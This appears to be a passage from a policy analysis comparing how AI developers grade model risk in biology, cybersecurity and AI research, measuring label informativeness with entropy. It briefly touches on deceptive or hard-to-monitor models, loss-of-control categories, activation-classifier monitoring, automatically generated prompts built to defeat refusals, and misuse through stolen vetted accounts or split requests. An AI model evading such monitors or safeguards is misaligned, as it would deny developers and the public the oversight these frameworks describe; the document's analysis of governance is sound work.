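Combining skill and stealth in one scale leaves some models without a matching tier. A model that works as well as an expert but is easy to monitor is too capable for the description of Tier 1 and not deceptive enough for Tier 2. OpenAI would have to choose a tier case by case, and readers could not tell from the label which ability the choice was based on. Separate scales for the two abilities would avoid this.

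### From one threshold to four levels

The next table compares five other developers. Meta's entry describes its April 2026 framework, and the others come from the collection METR published in December 2025.

| Developer | Levels | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four: Low, Medium, High, Critical | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Meta | Three: Moderate or lower, High, Critical | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
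| Amazon | Two, on either side of a Critical Capability Threshold | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| G42 | Two, on either side of a capability threshold | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds | Malicious use, loss of control |

Microsoft's scale for weapons closely resembles the one that OpenAI dropped. A model is rated Medium if it gives some help to experts who want to develop a known threat, and Low if it offers only public information or doesn't respond. On this scale, GPT-4o and deep research would probably still have different labels in biology, but the leading models of 2026 would all have the same label because they are well past the boundary between Low and Medium.

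The same word can also mean different things at different developers. If a model gave someone with a science degree meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, Microsoft and OpenAI would both call it High. At Amazon it would probably cross the Critical threshold, since Amazon has no lower one. A government official who compared the labels might think Amazon's model was more dangerous than an equally capable one from Microsoft or OpenAI.

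### Meta's new test for danger

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, which dates from July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta still refers to moderate, high and critical risk, but it changed how a model reaches the upper levels and what happens when a model reaches the highest one.

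Meta used to base its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to such a plan. This test is easier to meet, because a model can contribute substantially even when another tool would have made the plan possible. Unique enabling now matters only for Critical. A model is Critical if its release could uniquely enable a catastrophic plan and Meta can't reduce the risk enough under its planned form of release, or if continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to such a plan.

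The first of these conditions makes the level depend on how Meta releases the model as well as on what the model can do. Suppose a model could uniquely enable an attack, but filters on Meta's servers would reliably block the dangerous requests. Meta could rate it High if people used it only through those servers. If Meta published the weights, anyone could run the model without the filters, and it would be Critical. This makes sense for a company that sometimes publishes its weights, but it fits poorly with Meta's statement that the levels describe risk before safeguards. Readers can compare two Meta labels only if they know how the company planned to release each model.

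Meta also softened the consequence of reaching Critical. Its earlier framework promised that if a model reached this level and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The heading for Critical is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue once its safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate model. The new rule still amounts to a halt until then, so the practical difference may be small, but Meta no longer promises to stop as plainly as it did.

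Meta's rule for releasing High models has changed less. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, the company said in 2025 that it would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The new version keeps that target. The rule resembles one that OpenAI dropped in 2025. Meta usually judges the remaining risk by working through how an attack might unfold, so its assessment doesn't depend on a low score from a model that refuses to answer.

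Meta applies the same three levels to every danger, including the new loss of control category. In that category, Meta considers whether it could lose the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in use. It could lose the ability to evaluate a model if, for example, AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than staff can test for them. Meta's first report under the new framework covered Muse Spark, a model the company found was not autonomous enough to pose these risks.

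### Cut-offs in place of levels

Elon Musk's company xAI relies on test scores, while most developers use levels described in words. METR found that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, emphasise quantitative benchmarks much more than most of the others. xAI's August 2025 framework sets out numerical thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", which is a weaker commitment than a promise to use them.

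To see how a cut-off differs from a level, suppose a developer releases a model only if it completes at most 5 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that completes 1 percent and another that completes 4 percent both pass. Every released model passes, so the result alone gives readers no information to distinguish between them (its entropy is zero). But if the developer publishes the scores, readers can see that the second model completed four times as many tasks as the first, which they couldn't learn from a label such as "below High". Outsiders with access to the tasks could also check the result.

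A number like this is clearly measurable, as the EU code requires, while "substantial capability uplift", part of OpenAI's description of Tier 2 in cybersecurity, leaves much more to judgement. But the number is meaningful only for one test. If the tasks leak or become too easy, the developer needs a new test and a new cut-off, whereas a level described in words can stay the same. OpenAI combines the two approaches by using its cut-off scores only as evidence about whether a model has reached a described level.

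## Do models crowd into one level again after a revision?

In most categories, models do crowd into one level again after a revision. Under their current scales, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each give nearly all of their leading models the same label in biology and in AI research. OpenAI's cybersecurity scale is the exception, with models below High, at High and at Critical. Developers have also begun to give vetted customers more access than ordinary ones. GPT-6 Astra completes most requests for a proof-of-concept exploit from vetted users but almost none from ordinary users, although its cybersecurity label is Critical for both groups.

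### Three developers side by side

Each cell below gives the number of models at each level, followed by the entropy, in bits, of their designations. An entropy of zero means all the models have the same designation.

| Scale | Releases | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before April 2025 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 | 1 Low, 4 Medium (0.72) | 4 Low, 1 Medium (0.72) | 3 Low, 2 Medium (0.97) |
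| OpenAI, since April 2025 | o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 below High, 6 High (0.59) | 3 below High, 2 High, 2 Critical (1.56) | 6 below High, 1 High (0.59) |
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 3 at CBRN-3 (0) | No level | 3 below AI R&D-4 (0) |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | 3 at CB-1, 1 missing (0) | No level | 4 below the threshold (0) |
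| Google DeepMind, before September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think | 2 below critical (0) | 2 below critical (0) | 2 below critical (0) |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash | 3 below every level (0) | 3 below critical (0) | 3 below every level (0) |

Here, a precautionary designation counts as the level whose safeguards it triggered. CB-1 is Anthropic's current name for the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Google's alerts don't count because they are not levels. If they counted, the two models from before September 2025 would have an entropy of 1 bit in biology.

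The missing designation is Sonnet 5's in biology. Anthropic considered the model's help to would-be weapon makers "limited", but that doesn't establish whether the model reached CB-1. If it did not, the entropy of that group would be 0.81 bits instead of zero. Because one wrong guess could change the result for a whole group, the table leaves out Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4. It also omits most of OpenAI's cheaper or specialised models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for several of these from the autumn of 2026 alone, including GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra.

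The groups are too small for fine comparisons. With two models, the entropy can only be 0 or 1 bit. With seven, the smallest value above zero is 0.59 bits, which occurs when one model differs from the other six. OpenAI's current scale has this value in both biology and AI research. In biology, the model that differs is o3, the oldest of the seven, so the six models released since all have the same label. In AI research, it is the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra.

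OpenAI's two groups also differ in length, at about six months for the earlier one and 19 for the later one, which gave models in the later group longer to cross a threshold. In the shorter period from July to November 2026, OpenAI's three leading releases had an entropy of 0.92 bits in cybersecurity, not much more than the 0.72 before the revision, and zero in biology. The choice of models matters less. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safeguards as largely the same as GPT-5's. Adding GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to the later group would lower its cybersecurity entropy only from 1.56 to 1.53 bits.

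Entropy does not depend on the order of releases, but order matters to someone predicting the next model's label. Under OpenAI's current scale, guessing that each new leading model would have the same label as the last would have been right four times out of six in cybersecurity and five times out of six in each of the other categories. For Google's models since September 2025, the same guess would have been right every time.

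### Is the top level filling up?

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models are crowding into one level again. OpenAI designated three models Critical within eleven weeks, and it has no higher threshold to test them against. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical in biology, but only a Critical set in cybersecurity, where OpenAI no longer needs to ask whether its leading models are High.

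Adding a level above Critical would require harder tests as well as a new definition. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench and solved 99.2 percent of the problems in SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI allowed four attempts at each SRE-Bench problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 percent under the same conditions. ExploitBench and SRE-Bench couldn't show much improvement over Astra, but the security company Irregular's challenges could, because Astra failed more than half of them.

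OpenAI has not yet placed any model at Critical, the top level in biology. It is preparing for a model to reach that level, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to work out what such a model might do and how to test for it. If a model reaches Critical before the tests are good enough, OpenAI may have to make another precautionary designation.

### The range below the lowest threshold

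The three current scales cover 14 of the releases in the table, and 13 of those are below the lowest threshold for AI research. Models in that range differ in research ability. Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have the same designation, but Anthropic found Sonnet 5 less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. It judged Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5.

This crowding looks like the result of Anthropic's decision to remove AI R&D-4, but keeping a threshold set at a junior researcher's entire job might not have prevented it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places even that newer model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". To separate Sonnet 5 from Mythos 5, Anthropic would probably need a threshold for a more modest ability, such as running a standard experiment from a written plan.

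Anthropic may not want a level that separates the two models. They need different safeguards only if a moderately good research assistant is more dangerous than a mediocre one, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that it is. But for readers tracking how fast AI research is becoming automated, almost all of the interesting changes happen within this range.

### Doubt that doesn't go away

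A precautionary designation should be temporary, since better evidence can confirm or reverse it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI took only 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to designating it Critical, because it had working attacks as evidence. There is no equally clear demonstration in biology, where three of OpenAI's six High designations are explicitly precautionary. The latest of those three came more than a year after the first.

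Treating "High" and "High as a precaution" as separate labels would raise the entropy of the biology designations from 0.59 to 1.45 bits. Most of that increase would be spurious, because the extra label would mainly reflect how OpenAI phrased each announcement. OpenAI used the word "precaution" for Astra but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models have similar results on many of the same biology tests.

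Anthropic's uncertainty is now about a higher threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that this conclusion depends mostly on tests in which experts and non-experts tried to get useful help from the model. The model fell short in strategic judgement, original ideas and expressing the right level of confidence in its advice. Such tests are probably more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but they are slow, and the results depend on how skilfully the participants use the model.

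Anthropic nonetheless introduced protections against both kinds of weapon when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as gentic.news points out. When Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4, it gave the model a precautionary designation. It also added protections because of doubt about Mythos 5, but kept the lower designation. The designation alone therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was hesitant to rule out the higher one.

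The gentic.news analysis argues that poor measurement biases developers towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and proposes intermediate warning levels to counteract this. A developer could assign a warning level on weaker evidence, so the hesitation over Mythos 5 would have been visible in its label. But models might soon crowd into that level too. If tests can't settle whether a model has reached CB-2, every later model will probably be put at the warning level until somebody devises a better test.

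Anthropic has also left open whether a model reached a risk level. For its legal compliance framework, it tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run influence campaigns. The model scored in the range associated with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets.

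### How much depends on the wording

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, and within two months it had a model close to that threshold. The old wording referred to significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19.

Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which resembles the first half of the old threshold. The model might still not have crossed that threshold, because Anthropic did not say that the help extended to weapons of the scale it covered. But the model apparently did provide significant help, and the revision replaced that criterion with whether a model can replace rare experts. Mythos 5 probably can't, though this is uncertain. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the danger it was worried about more closely, and there is no sign that it did so to affect this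 model's label.

OpenAI's rewording had the opposite effect. Under its 2023 threshold for Critical, both Astra models might well have stayed at High. The cybersecurity labels of the seven current releases would then have an entropy of 0.99 bits instead of 1.56. Over a third of the information in these labels, OpenAI's most informative set, may therefore come from one sentence that it rewrote in 2025.

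### One model, several kinds of access

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for general use, and its filters block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Anthropic runs a verification programme for the life sciences, and when it released the models in September, it planned to offer Mythos through another programme for cybersecurity. It kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model and were released on 9 November.

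The two products overlap in who can use them and what they do. Every customer with an enterprise subscription can use Claude Security, a tool that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives them the benefit of the less restricted model for only one kind of task. Fable 5.1 will also look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, although Anthropic's filters still block riskier steps and some harmless requests. The earlier Fable 5 sent requests that set off the filters to an older model, Opus 4.8, so two customers who asked the same question about a virus could receive answers from models of different ability.

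OpenAI varies access to Astra in a similar way. Most people get the standard version. If an account seems high-risk, OpenAI can switch it to a stricter version that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. Vetted security workers can apply for Daybreak Blue, which permits more. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals have to verify their identity, and members who don't turn on extra account security get only standard access. A separate programme gives vetted organisations more help with biology.

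OpenAI measured how often two of its models completed security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol (High), standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra (Critical), standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For proof-of-concept exploits, the models differ by 2 or 3 percentage points under the same kind of access, while the kind of access makes a difference of 85 points for Sol and almost 90 for Astra. With standard access, the Critical model is slightly less helpful than the High one. A user's kind of access is therefore a better predictor of whether they can get an exploit from one of these models than the model's level is.

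These tasks are ordinary defensive work, so the table does not show that Sol is as dangerous as Astra. The two models differ on much harder problems, such as building a complete attack on a well-protected browser. Even vetted users get only limited help. With Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of all kinds of advanced cybersecurity work.

The kind of access can distinguish cases that share a level. In an invented example, 1,000 accounts use one model, of which 900 have standard access, 80 have the stricter version and 20 belong to vetted users. The model's level is the same for every account, so its entropy is zero. The kind of access has an entropy of 0.54 bits, and knowing it helps to predict what the model will do for each account.

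Developers can also restrict access to a model because of a risk for which they have no level. In April 2026 Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the company's policy, the policy did not require this, and Anthropic based the decision on a separate judgement about the model's hacking abilities. The policy has no threshold for cybersecurity, so the model's designations do not reflect one of the company's strictest limits on a release.

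### Why access cannot be a level

A level describes a model without its safeguards, so two products with the same weights must be at the same level, whatever filters they have. Anthropic follows this logic in its system card, testing Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's capabilities and Fable 5.1 to find out what the public will experience.

Access depends on the filters, the user and the purpose as well as the model. After a suspicious series of requests, OpenAI can move an account to the stricter version without changing the model's weights. The model rightly remains Critical because it could still do the same things for somebody else.

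The distinction is not exact, since what a model can do also depends on its tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* applied the High label to "this launch", which combined a model with a web browser and a terminal for running commands. But tools add to what a model can do, so a developer has to consider them when it looks for the worst case, while filters and vetting only limit who can reach it.

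Which description is more useful depends on the danger. A thief who copies the weights isn't constrained by the filters or the vetting, so the level is the better guide to how much security a model needs. A criminal with an ordinary subscription has to get past the filters, so the access rules matter more. For AI research, restrictions on customers are mostly irrelevant, because the main concern is the developer's own use.

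Access programmes also lack some of what makes levels useful. Levels have an order that anyone can learn, but there is no accepted ranking of Daybreak Blue, Anthropic's verification programmes and a product like Claude Security. Developers describe who qualifies in fairly general terms, such as "qualified organizations and practitioners", and an outsider can't easily check how carefully they vet applicants. Vetting can also fail after a user is approved. The threats OpenAI plans for include stolen accounts of trusted users and people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts.

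Access rules also can't give much early warning, because they take effect when a company offers a model to customers. A developer can announce a model's likely level before then, as OpenAI did almost four weeks ahead with Astra. If a company publishes a model's weights, all of these distinctions disappear, but the level still applies.

### Haven't the models earned their labels?

Models may crowd into one level because they have become more capable. OpenAI retired its tests for High in cybersecurity because they had become too easy for its models, which is good evidence that those models belong at High or above. If five models in a row are High, the scale is working as its designers intended when it gives them all the same label.

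This is a good explanation of the crowding in cybersecurity. It is less convincing in biology, where OpenAI's evidence is still mixed and some of the crowding comes from caution. Astra scored 45 percent on questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. That is below OpenAI's cutoff of 54 percent, which it based on human experts' results.

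Even a correct label can be uninformative, though. Steady progress makes the next model's High label both correct and easy to predict. By the autumn of 2026, anybody could have guessed that GPT-6.2 Astra would be at least High in biology, so the announcement added almost nothing to what people knew. Its High label in AI research was just as correct, as far as anyone can tell, but it was informative because six leading models before it had fallen short of that level.

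### Does the same level bring the same safeguards?

A developer might reply that it meant its levels to trigger safeguards, not to rank models, and that a crowded level still works if all the models in it need the same protection. Readers can check whether they do by looking at models that share a level.

The GPT-5.6 family is the best test, because its three models came out together with identical designations in every category. OpenAI still protected them differently, using "a tailored set of safeguards, adapted to each model's capability profile". For example, according to the later card for Astra, OpenAI first used activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. They monitor a model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. The card does not mention Luna, the cheapest of the three, so OpenAI apparently judged that a less capable model designated High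 could do without them.

That was probably a sensible decision, but OpenAI could not have based it on the level, since all three models were rated High. That rating set a minimum of serious protection against misuse, and staff had to look at each model's abilities to decide how much it needed.

Protection can also get stronger or weaker while the label and the list of safeguards stay the same. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol, and both are rated High in biology. On a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts designed to get round refusals, the older model refused 5.8 percent and the newer one 85.8 percent. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI used attack programs to generate prompts that would defeat earlier models. It also leaves out the filters that protect both models in normal use.

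Some of the evidence supports the developers. Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 to be at CB-1, like Fable 5, and released it with the same biological safeguards. The boundary between High and Critical in cybersecurity also affected what OpenAI required, since Astra got stronger protections than GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

Within a level, however, the choice of safeguards depends on judgements that the framework does not spell out. An outsider can check whether a model rated High has some kind of misuse protection, but OpenAI has published no rule that would let them work out that Terra needed activation classifiers and Luna did not.
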